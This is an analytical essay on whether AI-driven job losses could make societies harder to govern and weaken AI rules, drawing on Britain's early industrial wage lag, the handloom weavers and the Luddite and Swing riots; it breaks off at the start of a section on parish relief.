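# Whether societies can stay governable through a painful transition to transformative AI

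## The question and how past cases can bear on it

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that could change the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) cites a 2016 definition by Holden Karnofsky, then head of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, who had in mind a transition comparable to "the agricultural or industrial revolution". *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) uses a definition that is easier to measure, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025). It defines transformative AI as AI that raises the growth of total-factor productivity (the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital) to at least three to five times its historical average. In the strongest version, AI does all paid work better than people can.

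Neither definition covers who gains. In Britain, output per worker rose for some sixty years after 1780 while real wages (pay adjusted for prices) hardly moved. If AI takes away work or pay faster than new income reaches the people affected, their anger could make a country harder to govern just when it most needs to govern AI.

AI governance means the laws, agencies, agreements and company commitments that determine how AI is built and used. It includes safety tests before a model's release, limits on police use of face recognition, and any future treaties. A society is governable when its state can make, enforce and revise rules that most people accept, without a breakdown of order or resort to emergency rule. This definition combines public order, capacity and consent, which often do not occur together. Public order means that people can go about their lives without riots, sabotage or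 revolt. Capacity is the state's ability to make and enforce rules. An orderly country may lack it, for example if its parliament passes a law on AI testing that no agency has the engineers to apply. Consent means that people treat a rule as binding even when they voted against the government that made it. A police state may keep order for decades with little consent. AI governance depends mostly on capacity and consent, and both can decline while public order holds.

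### From lost work to weaker rules

The worry is that people lose work or pay because of AI, the loss turns into political anger, the anger changes governments or their priorities, and the rules on AI then weaken. All four steps have to happen for the worry to come true. If each had a seven in ten chance of happening once the earlier ones had, all four would happen about one time in four.

The loss may turn out to be small, because AI may make workers more productive without replacing them, or new jobs may absorb those it displaces. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, modelled three paths for the US economy to 2030. In the mildest, AI raises the unemployment rate by a tenth of a percentage point. In the most extreme, nearly one in five cognitive workers (managers, professionals, sales and office staff) is out of work. The researchers don't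 assign probabilities to these paths, and they note that AI has had only muted effects on the labour market so far.

Hardship also does not always become anger at anyone in particular. People may blame themselves or foreign competition, drop out of politics, or receive enough help to get by. In Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (2026), the political economist Andy Hall separates anxiety about AI from backlash, by which he means concrete demands for punitive policies. He guesses that backlash would require both a two-percentage-point rise in unemployment and a public story that blames AI, though he admits that the number is arbitrary. Anton Leicht, a Carnegie Endowment fellow who writes on the politics of AI, argues in a 2026 ChinaTalk interview, *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, that a few local cases could be enough, since firms already blame AI for layoffs that have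 other causes and politicians have strong incentives to amplify that story. Anger can also spread well beyond the people who are directly harmed. Hall cites the economist George Stigler, who observed in 1973 that recessions move far more votes than the newly unemployed could cast. Later research suggests that this is because voters judge the economy by how people like themselves are doing.

Whether anger changes a government depends on the electoral system, the date of the next vote and what else voters care about. Angry voters may also split among parties that agree about AI. Hall's Free Systems essay uses a rule of thumb that the US president's party loses about one percentage point of the vote when unemployment rises by one point, which is enough to decide a close election. But that estimate comes from ordinary recessions, when output and jobs fall together. Nobody has measured how voters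 respond when unemployment rises in a boom.

### How anger could weaken the rules on AI

The last step is the least obvious, because one might expect angry voters to want more control over AI. Things could still go wrong in four ways.

A government facing a surge of benefit claims runs short of money and attention. It gives the claims its legislative time and its best officials, while its wage tax revenue shrinks. An agency that tests AI models has to compete for what remains.

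Rules may also change with each election. Leicht, in *The AI Takeoff Political Economy* (2025), warned that because American technology leaders had allied with one party, the next change of power could bring sudden repeal or vengefully strict regulation. A company has little reason to build costly safety systems around a rule it expects to be repealed in four years. President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on his first day in office in January 2025. Unemployment was low then, so such reversals can happen without a labour shock, but a shock would make them more frequent by turning out more governments.

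A government that relies on a technology for growth or tax revenue may be unwilling to slow it. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, argues that the welfare states built after industrialisation have become largely unaffordable, and that policymakers desperate for growth will therefore give AI firms a legal and regulatory sphere of their own. Leicht says in the ChinaTalk interview that no government will pass a policy that crashes the stock market. He also objects to public stakes in AI developers, because a treasury that depends on a few companies for revenue has a motive to protect them. Payments funded from AI profits might therefore calm people who lost their jobs but also make the state more reluctant to regulate the companies that fund them.

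The fourth way is through emergency powers. Rogoff observes in *Kenneth Rogoff warns that the quest for AI dominance is driving governments...* (2026) that social instability gives governments opportunities to extend their authority in the name of order, equality or national security. Some AI rules restrain the state itself, such as limits on surveillance, and a government that fears unrest would find those rules the most inconvenient.

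This last step would also fail if both main parties supported the rules, if agencies had their own funding, or if officials wanted controls for reasons unrelated to jobs. The third happened in the United States in 2026. According to the ChinaTalk interview, an administration publicly committed to leaving AI alone intervened abruptly after Anthropic's Mythos model proved very good at finding software flaws. Bankers and security officials drove that change without a mass movement behind them.

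Leicht's worry in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy* (2025) extends beyond the effects of job losses. He argues that sound policy requires voters who can hold policymakers to account, policymakers who can tell which measures would serve those voters, and a state that can carry the measures out, if necessary by agreement with other states. He expects the wide deployment of human-level AI to damage all three. Displaced professionals would push politics towards crackdowns on the technology or unsustainable social spending. Unequal access to AI between countries would raise the risk of conflict. Slow-moving legislatures would face alarms on so many subjects that they could not tell which ones mattered. Governments would then have to make decisions about systems more capable than people when they were least able to do so. He concludes that those who worry about superintelligence should work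 now on ordinary matters such as labour markets and the competence of governments.

The argument depends on a gap of some years between human-level and superhuman AI, and Leicht accepts that it fails if superhuman AI follows almost at once. He supports the argument with historical analogies. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, uses similar analogies to Tsarist Russia and Weimar Germany, but cautions that they do not establish a simple path from technological change to political breakdown. War, repression and weak constitutions also contributed in those countries.

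### The opposing view

The opposing argument is that public anger produces strong rules. When the public hardly thinks about AI, the few companies with a great deal at stake usually get their way. Job losses would give millions of voters a personal reason to care, and parties would compete to offer them protection. McGuire, in *The Coming AI Backlash* (2026), written for the Council on Foreign Relations, predicts that AI policy will be the most important issue in the 2028 US presidential election. He cites polling in which 26 percent of voters feel positive about AI and 46 percent negative, and counts more than 1,200 AI-related bills in state legislatures in 2025. He argues that the near absence of federal regulation cannot last under that pressure, and that only the form of the coming rules is in doubt.

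This view has historical support. Hall notes in Free Systems that the New Deal, the American reforms of the 1930s, took shape under pressure from strikes and from populists with more radical plans. Carvalho attributes unemployment insurance, pensions and public education to governments' fear of socialist revolution. If this view is right, a calm public would be the greater danger to AI governance, because it would let companies set the rules.

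Both sides expect demand for AI rules to rise, but they differ over what angry voters would get. Hall foresees bans on AI in particular sectors, a requirement that workers consent to automation, and much heavier taxes. Leicht, in the ChinaTalk interview, thinks that 10 percent unemployment would halt the deployment of AI but not its development. Laboratories would go on building stronger models for internal use, where he sees the most serious risks, such as theft of a model or loss of control over it. Voters could therefore win strict rules about jobs that did nothing for safety. McGuire himself warns that delay makes a hasty and badly designed response more likely. His position and Leicht's are closer than they first appear, and they disagree about whether a government under pressure can still write competent rules.

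### Why compensation is proposed

Compensation is meant to keep people's losses from turning into anger. The economist Nicholas Kaldor gave the standard argument for it in a 1939 article in the *Economic Journal*. His example was the repeal of the Corn Laws, the tariffs that kept grain expensive in Britain until 1846. Free trade made bread cheaper and landlords poorer. Kaldor reasoned that because it also raised total real income, the government could tax those who gained and fully compensate the landlords, leaving nobody worse off. Suppose AI brings a country's firms and customers 100 billion a year and costs its workers 60 billion in pay. A transfer of 60 billion would restore the workers' income and still leave the firms and customers 40 billion ahead.

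Kaldor thought it was enough that the winners *could* pay the losers. Whether they should was a political question, on which he thought economists had no special authority. The argument from stability requires actual payment, because knowing that a transfer is possible does not calm a displaced clerk. The money may not arrive, or may not help, for several reasons. The taxes that fund it reduce the gain. Officials must work out who lost because of AI and who would have lost anyway. Some losses, such as standing or a career, have no obvious price. Hall also objects that a bargain AI companies draw up in advance resembles a settlement offer that one party makes before the other has come to the table.

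### Judging whether it worked

Past attempts can be judged by the same few measures. Reach is the share of the people harmed who receive the help meant for them. If 100,000 people lose their jobs and 30,000 of them get a payment, reach is 30 percent. Liu would also track the delay between a measurable loss and the arrival of support, which matters because savings run out and anger may harden while people wait. Income recovery is the share of lost income that the help replaces. A worker who earned 50,000 a year, now earns 35,000 and receives 6,000 has recovered 40 percent of the loss. Strictly, the loss should be measured against what the worker would have earned by keeping the job, including any raises. The effect on unrest or votes is the change in riots, strikes or support for protest parties that the help caused. A scheme can do well on one measure and badly on another, for instance by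 restoring the income of the few people it reaches without affecting an election. For AI governance, it also matters what happened to the rules on the trade or technology that caused the loss.

The effect on votes is the hardest to establish. Governments send aid where the damage is worst, so a simple comparison would show more anger in places that got more aid, and could suggest that aid causes anger. Researchers avoid this problem by using natural experiments, in which similar people are treated differently because of an accident of rules or geography.

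Suppose firms in several hundred towns replace their call-centre staff with AI, and parliament votes a grant for every affected town that had more than 20,000 residents at the last census. A town of 20,100 gets the grant and a town of 19,900 does not, although both lost similar jobs in the same year. If a protest party then gains five points in towns just above the threshold and nine points in towns just below it, the grant probably reduced the party's gain by about four points. The estimate applies only to that grant and to towns of about that size. It would be unreliable if mayors had inflated their census returns to qualify, or if some other benefit began at the same threshold.

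### Where AI may differ from the past

Even a well-measured past case may be a poor guide to AI, first because AI may change work much faster. Britain's wage lag lasted for two generations. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Nearly all the difference from the milder scenarios appears after 2027, so governments would have little warning. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects a slower process, in which AI takes over jobs task by task before eliminating them. That would be gentler, but workers' losses would be harder to compensate because most schemes begin when someone is laid off.

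AI could also affect far more kinds of work at once. Industrial machines took over particular physical tasks, and people moved to work that called for more thought. Carvalho doubts that people will be able to make a similar move when machines also compete in thinking. In the same extreme scenario, output in 2030 is 32 percent higher than it would have been without AI, while labour's share of national income falls from 60 to 45 percent. Workers as a group therefore earn almost exactly what they would have earned anyway (1.32 × 0.45 ≈ 0.59, compared with 0.60 without AI), and nearly all of the gain goes to the owners of capital. Kaldor's condition would hold by a wide margin. Wages in cognitive jobs fall 11.5 percent below their path without AI, and wages in other jobs rise 34 percent above it. The model leaves out advances in robotics, which could reverse the gains of builders and electricians.

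The people affected would also be different. Past schemes mostly served factory workers and miners in particular towns, many of them late in their careers. In their *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek report an estimate that 7.2 million American workers are both highly exposed to AI and poorly placed to adapt, most of them in clerical and administrative jobs. Many other exposed workers have the skills to move to other work. Leicht worries most about young graduates. He points out in the ChinaTalk interview that early retirement can give a displaced 55-year-old steelworker a tolerable settlement, but nothing comparable exists for a 23-year-old whose career never starts. Most compensation is calculated from the recipient's previous wage, which a graduate who has never been hired does not have.

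## Wages and output in Britain, 1780 to 1840

People who predict that AI will enrich its owners while workers wait to benefit usually point to Britain's early industrialisation. The economic historian Robert Allen (2009) estimated in *Engels' pause* that output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage rose by only 12 percent. Over the next sixty years, he estimated, output per worker rose by 90 percent and the real wage by 123 percent. Allen named the period of slow wage growth after Friedrich Engels, whose 1845 book on the English working class described mill owners growing rich while their employees stayed poor.

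His annual growth rates place most of the lag in the early nineteenth century:

| Period | Output per worker (% a year) | Real wage (% a year) | Total-factor productivity (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03 | 1.61 | 0.89 |

Before 1800 wages and output both rose slowly, with wages slightly ahead. Between 1800 and 1830 output per worker rose by about a fifth, while real wages did not rise. Someone who started work at ten in 1800 was forty before real wages began to rise. Wages then grew more slowly than output until around the middle of the century. After 1860 they grew faster than output, and by about 1900 labour's share of national income had returned to its late eighteenth-century level.

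Labour's share is roughly the average wage divided by output per worker, so it falls whenever wages grow more slowly than output. For example, if a worker produced goods worth 100 pounds a year in 1780 and earned 60 pounds, labour's share was 60 percent. If output per worker then rose by 46 percent and pay by 12 percent, the worker of 1840 would produce 146 pounds' worth and earn about 67 pounds, a share of 46 percent. The worker would earn a little more, but the amount left for the owners of capital and land would nearly double, from 40 pounds to 79. Allen's own estimate of the fall is smaller, from about 60 percent in the late eighteenth century to around half in the mid-nineteenth.

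### Allen's explanation

Allen attributes the lag to a shortage of capital, in which he includes houses and city streets as well as machines and buildings. The new inventions let a worker produce more, but only with more equipment, and every factory job needed housing in a growing town. Employers could not easily use more workers in place of equipment. Allen puts the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at about 0.2, so if capital becomes 10 percent more expensive relative to labour, employers reduce the capital they use per worker by only about 2 percent. Demand for capital therefore jumped, and its owners could charge more for it.

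The supply of capital grew slowly because few people saved. Household budgets of the period suggest that workers on average saved nothing. Allen estimates that capitalists saved about 20 percent of their income and landlords about 14 percent, and that in 1760 the country invested only about 6 percent of its output. With capital so scarce, the rate of profit rose from about 10 percent a year in the late eighteenth century to over 20 percent in the middle of the nineteenth, and capital's share of national income rose from 20 percent to over 40 percent. The population was also growing fast, so more workers competed for work while equipment was scarce, and wages stagnated.

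In this account, high profits eventually ended the shortage. At Allen's saving rates, an economy that pays 20 percent of its income to capitalists and 20 percent to landlords invests about 7 percent of that income. If the capitalists' share rises to 42 percent and the landlords' falls to 10, investment rises to nearly 10 percent, even though each group saves the same proportion of its income as before. After some decades, the stock of capital was growing as fast as the new methods required, and rising productivity began to raise wages. Allen observes that Marx was right to expect income to shift from workers to capitalists but wrong about what would follow, because the capitalists invested part of their gains.

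Allen tested the idea by simulating the British economy with some of its features removed. Without the acceleration in technical progress, there was no growth and no rise in inequality. With the acceleration but without the population boom, wages almost kept pace with output, because savings no longer had to equip and house so many extra people. But population growth alone cannot have held wages down, since it continued just as fast after 1860 while wages rose.

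The best evidence for the model is that its simulated wages turned upward at about the right date after Allen set its parameters to match total output and the 1770 and 1860 divisions of income. But a good fit to one country's history does not rule out other causes. Allen also reports that the model works almost as well when fitted to a rival wage series with a much smaller lag, so its success is weak evidence for either series over the other.

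### The handloom weavers

The flat national average included people whose pay collapsed. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, follow the weavers who made cotton cloth on handlooms, mostly at home. The mechanisation of spinning at first made these weavers prosperous. Early in the eighteenth century it took over 50,000 hours to spin 100 pounds of cotton into yarn, and by about 1795 machines had cut that to 300. Cheap yarn raised demand for weavers, and many of the spinners displaced by the machines took up weaving. The number of handloom weavers grew from 108,000 in 1788 to 184,000 in 1806.

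In 1806 a handloom weaver earned about 240 pence (one pound) a week, twice the 121 pence a cotton factory hand earned. By 1820 the weaver earned 99 pence and the factory hand 124. Average weekly pay across the cotton industry, the country's most inventive trade, fell from 200 pence to 108. A parliamentary committee later calculated that a weaver's weekly pay could buy 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds around 1820, averaged over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat.

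Merchants paid weavers by the piece, so incomes varied widely. Weavers also seem to have worked longer hours as rates fell, in which case weekly earnings understate the drop in hourly pay. Some of the evidence comes from weavers who were petitioning Parliament for help and had reason to exaggerate, but unsympathetic witnesses described the same decline.

Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the collapse in weavers' pay mainly to the power loom, but the dates suggest that something else contributed. Average pay in cotton had already fallen by a quarter, to 150 pence, by 1815. A count in 1813 found only 2,400 power looms in the whole country, and early models worked hardly faster than a skilled person. Weaving was easy to learn and needed little money to start, so newcomers kept entering the trade, which probably pushed pay down before the machines did. By 1820 there were 14,150 power looms, and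 by the mid-1820s one boy minding two of them could produce up to fifteen times as much as a weaver at home. Allen (2018), in *The hand-loom weaver and the power loom*, adds that the weavers' prosperity helped to bring the machine into use, because high earnings in the 1790s made it worth developing a power loom that would have been too inefficient to be profitable if weavers had earned little.

The number of handloom weavers rose to 240,000 in 1820 and stayed there until 1831, despite the collapse in their pay. Some did not want to give up the independence of working at home for factory discipline, but most had no other work to go to. In 1820 cotton factories employed 126,000 people in total, only 11,000 of them in weaving, and other kinds of factory work expanded only during the 1820s. The number of handloom weavers had fallen to 40,000 by 1850, about thirty years after their pay collapsed.

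In 1819 the economist David Ricardo told Parliament that machines did not reduce the need for workers. Two years later he added a chapter to his main work admitting that they could. Acemoglu and Johnson think he had first generalised from spinning, where displaced workers quickly found new work, and then saw that weavers fared worse.

### How large the lag was

Historians largely agree about money wages in this period, and much of their disagreement is about prices. In 1983 Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson argued that real wages had nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850. Charles Feinstein's more detailed price index, published in 1998, put the rise between 1780 and 1840 at only 12 percent, the figure Allen made famous. Gregory Clark's later index implies a rise of 46.5 percent over the same period. Humphries and Weisdorf (2019), in *Unreal wages?*, avoided day wages because nobody knows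 how many days a year labourers worked. They used the pay of workers hired by the year, which rose by 35 percent.

Clark's and Feinstein's estimates of real wages differ largely because of how they treat bread, the biggest item in a working family's budget. Clark calculated the price of bread from the price of wheat because he thought bakers had changed the quality of their loaves. Allen preferred recorded prices for a standard loaf of legally defined quality, and argued that bread and wheat prices had moved apart because of cheaper milling and more competition. Clark's first index also gave bread and flour only 18.5 percent of household spending, partly based on a political pamphlet from 1734. He later raised this to around 30 percent, close to Allen's figure. From 1815 to 1851, real wages rise by 51 percent in Clark's series, 21 percent in Feinstein's and 25 percent in Allen's combination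 of the two.

Allen's price index has the better evidence behind it, and even Crafts, a leading sceptic of Engels' pause, uses it. In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (2020), he keeps Feinstein's money wages and Allen's prices but finds that wages lagged less behind output per worker. He points out that Allen's own index gives a real wage rise of 18 percent, not 12, and that Allen's sources, properly combined, give a rise in output per worker of 39 percent, not 46. Newer annual estimates of national output by Stephen Broadberry and colleagues put the rise in output per worker at 38 percent.

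Crafts's more important correction is to calculate labour's share by comparing wages with the price of what workers make, whereas Allen had compared them with the price of what workers buy. For example, a mill hand might weave 10 yards of cloth a week, which the mill sells at 12 pence a yard, and receive 60 of the 120 pence. If a new machine doubles the hand's output and competition halves the price, the mill still takes in 120 pence and pays the hand 60, so the hand's share is still half. But output per worker has doubled, while a wage spent mostly on bread and rent buys hardly more than before. The gain has gone to buyers of cloth, many of them abroad.

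Crafts finds that pay, measured against the price of national output, rose by 44 percent between 1780 and 1840, slightly more than output per worker. Labour's share of national income rose from 56 percent in 1800 to 59 percent in 1840. The share going to profits also rose, from 17 percent in 1770 to 31 percent in 1860, but at the expense of land rents, which fell from 22 percent to under 9 percent. Crafts calls this a redistribution from the old rich to the new rich.

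Allen had anticipated part of the objection by also calculating the shares in current money, without adjusting for prices. He found that labour's share fell from 50 percent in 1801 to 45 percent in 1841, but that calculation used older estimates of national income. His later work uses social tables, which are estimates made at the time of the number and income of families in each class. It puts labour's share at 56.6 percent in both 1798 and 1846, so the evidence on the labour share now favours Crafts.

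Real wages remain nearly flat after Crafts's corrections. In his figures, a worker's pay bought only 14 percent more in 1830 than in 1770, while output per worker rose by 25 percent. People judge their position by what their pay buys, so the slow rise in purchasing power matters more for a country's stability than a steady labour share.

### War, tariffs and the price of food

A rival explanation attributes workers' hardship mostly to events that had little to do with machinery. Britain was at war with France for most of the years from 1793 to 1815, several harvests failed, and the Corn Laws kept out cheap foreign grain. The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (2026) concludes that "the villains of the Industrial Revolution were politicians, not machines". On this reading, employers paid workers a reasonably fair share of sales revenue, but workers suffered because food became expensive. ITIF's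 *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*, a 2025 commentary from a Washington think tank that argues for rapid adoption of new technology, adds the cost of servicing the war debt as a cause. It also contends that productivity grew so slowly that there was little new output for workers or owners to capture.

Crafts estimates that output per worker grew by only 0.3 percent a year between 1800 and 1830, half the rate Allen estimates. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but in 1830 all the steam engines in Britain produced about 165,000 horsepower, roughly as much as a thousand modern cars, and steam had added almost nothing to growth. Even a small wage rise looks respectable given the surge in population. Crafts estimates that in earlier centuries, population growth as large as Britain's up to 1820 would have cut real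 wages by about a quarter.

The evidence for blaming politicians is weaker. Living standards did not jump after peace came in 1815. Crafts's index of what wages could buy, set at 100 in 1770, stood at 110 in 1810, 112 in 1820 and 114 in 1830. It reached 127 by 1840, six years before Parliament repealed the Corn Laws. The jump to 149 by 1850 fits the view that the tariffs had mattered. But part of the gap between wages measured in food and wages measured in output came from the falling price of exports such as cotton cloth. A given quantity of British exports bought little more than half as many imports in 1840 as in 1801. Machines were making cloth cheaper, so they helped create the gap that The Economist attributes to politics.

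ITIF also distrusts the phrase "Engels's pause" because it attributes the phrase to Engels, but Allen coined it. Allen left war and tariffs out of his model and argued that they were probably incidental because the model reproduced the path of wages without them. This overstates what a good fit can prove. The causes could also have worked together, since a country short of savings would have found it harder to pay for a long war as well as for houses and factories.

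Pessimists have restated their case too. Fortune (2026) compared the AI boom with a Britain where pay stagnated for more than fifty years, a claim that fits the Feinstein series but not Clark's or Humphries and Weisdorf's. The MIT Stone Center's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026) dates the stagnation more carefully, from the late 1700s into the 1820s. It relies mainly on the weavers, and concludes that new technology raises wages only when it creates new tasks or new demand elsewhere and workers have enough power to claim a share. Crafts accepts that the effect on weavers was devastating but disputes that their experience was typical of British workers.

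In *Why are we still arguing about the industrial revolution?* (Financial Times), O'Connor remarks that such arguments about the past are often proxies for arguments about the future. That may be why the two sides rarely engage with each other's evidence. Those who expect AI to help workers cite national averages, while those who fear it cite the weavers.

### How the lag ended

Real wages began to rise steadily during the 1830s. All the accounts are compatible with the simplest explanation, that productivity growth had become fast enough to raise them. In Crafts's figures, growth in output per worker tripled after 1830, to 0.9 percent a year, and real wage growth rose from 0.15 percent a year to 1 percent. Steam contributed 0.02 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker before 1830, 0.2 from 1830 to 1850, and 0.4 from 1850 to 1870, almost a century after Watt's patent.

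Allen's answer, that investment caught up, is partly supported. Investment rose to about 11 percent of output in the 1830s and 1840s, but his reason for the rise is less secure because it depends on a large shift of income from workers to capitalists that Crafts does not find. With Allen's saving rates and Crafts's income shares, investment rises only from about 6 percent of national income in 1770 to about 7 percent in 1860. This check is rough because Allen estimated the saving rates from his own income shares. But it suggests that much of the extra investment had another source, such as the railway building of the 1840s, which Allen accepts his model does not fully capture.

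Acemoglu and Johnson emphasise new kinds of work. Railways, which spread after the Liverpool and Manchester line opened in 1830, needed drivers, repairers and clerks, and heavy industry later created similar jobs. They say such jobs became widespread after 1850, which is too late to explain the first rise in wages. Crafts offers evidence that this growth began earlier. Between 1798 and 1846 the lower middle class, which includes many clerks and shopkeepers, grew from 9 to 15 percent of families.

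Acemoglu and Johnson also credit the vote and trade unions, which changed the balance of power between employers and workers. Real wages were already rising when fewer than one man in five could vote and unions were weak, so political power cannot have started the recovery. It may help explain why wages grew faster than output after 1860, but nobody has measured how much of that growth it caused. Cheap American grain raised living standards further, but it arrived in quantity only after 1870, too late to have ended the lag.

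### What the case implies for a faster technology

Britain's experience is not a precedent for mass unemployment. Employment grew from 4.5 million in 1760 to 12 million in 1860, and The Economist is right that no technology has yet put large numbers out of work for long. This record is only partly reassuring if AI affects many kinds of work at once.

The weavers' experience applies better to AI. Pay in an occupation can fall by more than half in fourteen years while total employment grows, and people may stay in it for decades afterwards if there is no other work nearby. Early prosperity is not a reliable sign of safety. Mechanisation made weavers richer for about twenty years before it ruined them, and their high pay gave inventors a reason to replace them. A profession whose earnings rise because AI does part of its work cheaply could follow the same course, and much faster if the replacement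 is software that its makers can copy at once.

Allen's model is a poorer guide, because its lag ends only under conditions that may not hold for AI. Li Jia and Zhang Dandan compare the two cases in *恩格斯停顿会重演吗？* ("Will Engels' Pause Recur?", Caixin, 2026). Modern capital markets can raise money far faster than Georgian mill owners could save it, so a shortage of capital need not last for decades. But AI needs computing power and electricity that take time to build, its equipment wears out or becomes obsolete quickly, and a small group owns most of it. These features could keep profits high even when investment is plentiful.

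Li and Zhang see a larger difference in how investment affects demand for workers. In Allen's Britain, more equipment raised that demand because production needed both machines and people. If AI mainly replaces people, further investment could lower demand for them, and the investment that ended the British wage lag would prolong a modern one. If firms use AI mainly to extend what people can do and to create new products and industries, investment could again raise wages. They therefore think the outcome depends heavily on how firms apply the technology.

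The transition to transformative AI may also be about ten times faster. Even in Allen's pessimistic figures, labour's share of income took half a century or more to fall by about 10 percentage points, while in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues it falls by more than that by 2030. The British record cannot show how wages would respond to such rapid change, because output per worker never grew much faster than 1 percent a year.

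The Economist lists the signs that would separate AI from earlier technologies. American output per person would grow faster than 2.5 percent a year, a rate no leading economy has sustained, while real wages stayed weak and profits jumped. Many industries would lose large numbers of jobs at once, most likely during a recession, when firms have to cut costs to survive. A collapse confined to one trade, like that of the weavers, could happen without any of these signs appearing.

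## Machine breaking, poor relief and reform in England, 1795 to 1834

While real wages stood still, English workers repeatedly attacked the machines, employers and officials they blamed. From 1811, textile workers who claimed to follow an invented leader, Ned Ludd, broke into workshops in the Midlands and the north. Stocking knitters in Nottinghamshire smashed knitting frames that employers used to make cheap goods at low rates of pay. Cloth finishers in Yorkshire attacked shearing frames, and crowds in Lancashire attacked mills with power looms. The government sent thousands of soldiers, and in 1812 Parliament made breaking a knitting frame punishable by death. In January 1813 the authorities in York hanged seventeen men for Luddite offences.

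By 1819 the protest had become political. That August about 60,000 people gathered in Manchester, which had no member of Parliament, to call for reform, as Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?* recounts. Cavalry charged the crowd, killing up to 18 people and injuring hundreds. The government first responded to what became known as the Peterloo Massacre with more repression.

The largest wave of unrest began among farm labourers in Kent in August 1830. Over the next two years, rioters burned barns and haystacks, extorted money and food, and sent landlords threatening letters signed "Captain Swing", a mythical figure. *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) counts more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone. They also drove out overseers of the poor, the parish officials in charge of relief,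 according to a summary quoted in Conversable Economist's *The Captain Swing Riots* (2019). Army units put the rising down, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. The government hanged nineteen of the condemned and transported hundreds of other rioters to Australia.

### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

In winter, labourers threshed grain by hand, separating it from its husks with a flail, a jointed stick swung overhead. This work provided up to half of their winter income. Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine in 1786, and farmers bought it in larger numbers after 1810, when it became cheaper and more reliable. A horse-driven machine let one worker do the work of five, and a water-driven one the work of ten. Women and boys could help run the machine, so it created no skilled jobs for the men it replaced.

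Caprettini and Voth searched nearly 119,000 issues of 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to 1830 to find out where threshing machines had spread. They found 549 advertisements, mostly for farms that had a machine or from makers who listed their customers, and added the machines recorded in official farm surveys. They compared the machines' locations with a catalogue of the riots across 9,674 parishes, the smallest units of English local government. Riots broke out in 26.1 percent of parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6 percent of those without one.

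This comparison could mislead in either direction. Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, which would hide part of the effect. Parishes with machines may also have differed in other ways that made riots more likely. The researchers therefore used soil type as a natural experiment. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, because oats and barley were cheaper to thresh by hand. British clay held too much water to suit wheat, so farmers sowed it more often on lighter land. Soil type thus made some parishes more likely than others to get machines, for reasons unrelated to how inclined their labourers were to riot.

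Parishes entirely on heavy soil had about half as many threshing machines as parishes with no heavy soil, and about half as many riots. Soil type did not predict unrest before 1830. Caprettini and Voth estimate that one extra machine, installed because the land suited it, led to about 6.5 more riots.

That figure looks implausibly high, since the average parish had 0.3 riots. Much of it is probably due to machines missing from the records. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of these had an advertisement that mentioned one. If that rate held everywhere, each recorded machine would stand for about nine real ones, and the effect would be about 0.7 riots per machine. The correction is rough, but the smaller number is easier to believe and still large.

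The soil comparison also requires that wheat land did not cause riots in some other way, for example because wheat parishes had more landless labourers or stingier relief. Caprettini and Voth found that heavy-soil and light-soil parishes had similar population densities, shares of farm workers, shares of land under cereals and spending on the poor. The spending check is the weakest because the figures cover only about an eighth of the parishes.

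Machines were more strongly linked to riots where labourers had fewer other ways to make a living. Caprettini and Voth split the parishes by their distance from 15 manufacturing centres. The link was only a third as strong in the nearer half as in the farther half, probably because men who lost threshing work could move to a town and find a job. The link was also stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land, turning shared pasture into private fields. The researchers attribute this to labourers losing the cow or sheep they once kept on the common, which left them with only their wages. Both results are simple correlations, which the researchers call suggestive, because the soil method was too weak to use on half the parishes.

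The enclosure explanation is less certain. According to the economic historian George Boyer, recent research suggests that only a small share of labourers had rights to common land and the south-east had little open common left by 1750. Enclosed districts may have had more riots because their farms were larger and employed more wage labourers. The result for towns fits the experience of the handloom weavers, whose pay collapsed while factories offered them few other jobs.

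### Food prices or machines

One objection, largely right for the eighteenth century, is that riots followed the price of food more closely than the spread of machines. In *What Did the Old Poor Law Really Accomplish?*, Greif and Iyigun (2013) count 101 significant riots and protests between 1770 and 1806, of which 21 were over food and 13 over new technology. In their county data, food riots were more common when wheat was expensive, after adjusting for other differences between counties.

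Food prices also help explain why the Swing riots broke out when they did. Threshing machines had been spreading for twenty years before 1830 without a general rising. A poor harvest in 1828–29 and an unusually wet spring and summer in 1830 came just before the riots, and news of revolutions in France and Belgium may have encouraged the later ones. But high bread prices hurt families in every county, so they cannot easily explain why parishes on light soil rioted about twice as often as those on clay. A royal commission later attributed 300 of the 410 cases it examined to low wages and unemployment, and the rest to agitators or beer shops.

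Machines were not the only local cause. About nine in ten of the parishes that rioted had no recorded machine, though many must have had unrecorded ones. Riots also spread as labourers copied their neighbours. *Structural factors or contagion?* (Aidt and Leon, 2018) tries to separate this copying from local conditions, and finds that the type of farming and the labourers' capacity to organise both mattered. Probably the harvest and the example of other riots determined when labourers rioted, and the machines explain much of where they did.

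### How parish relief worked

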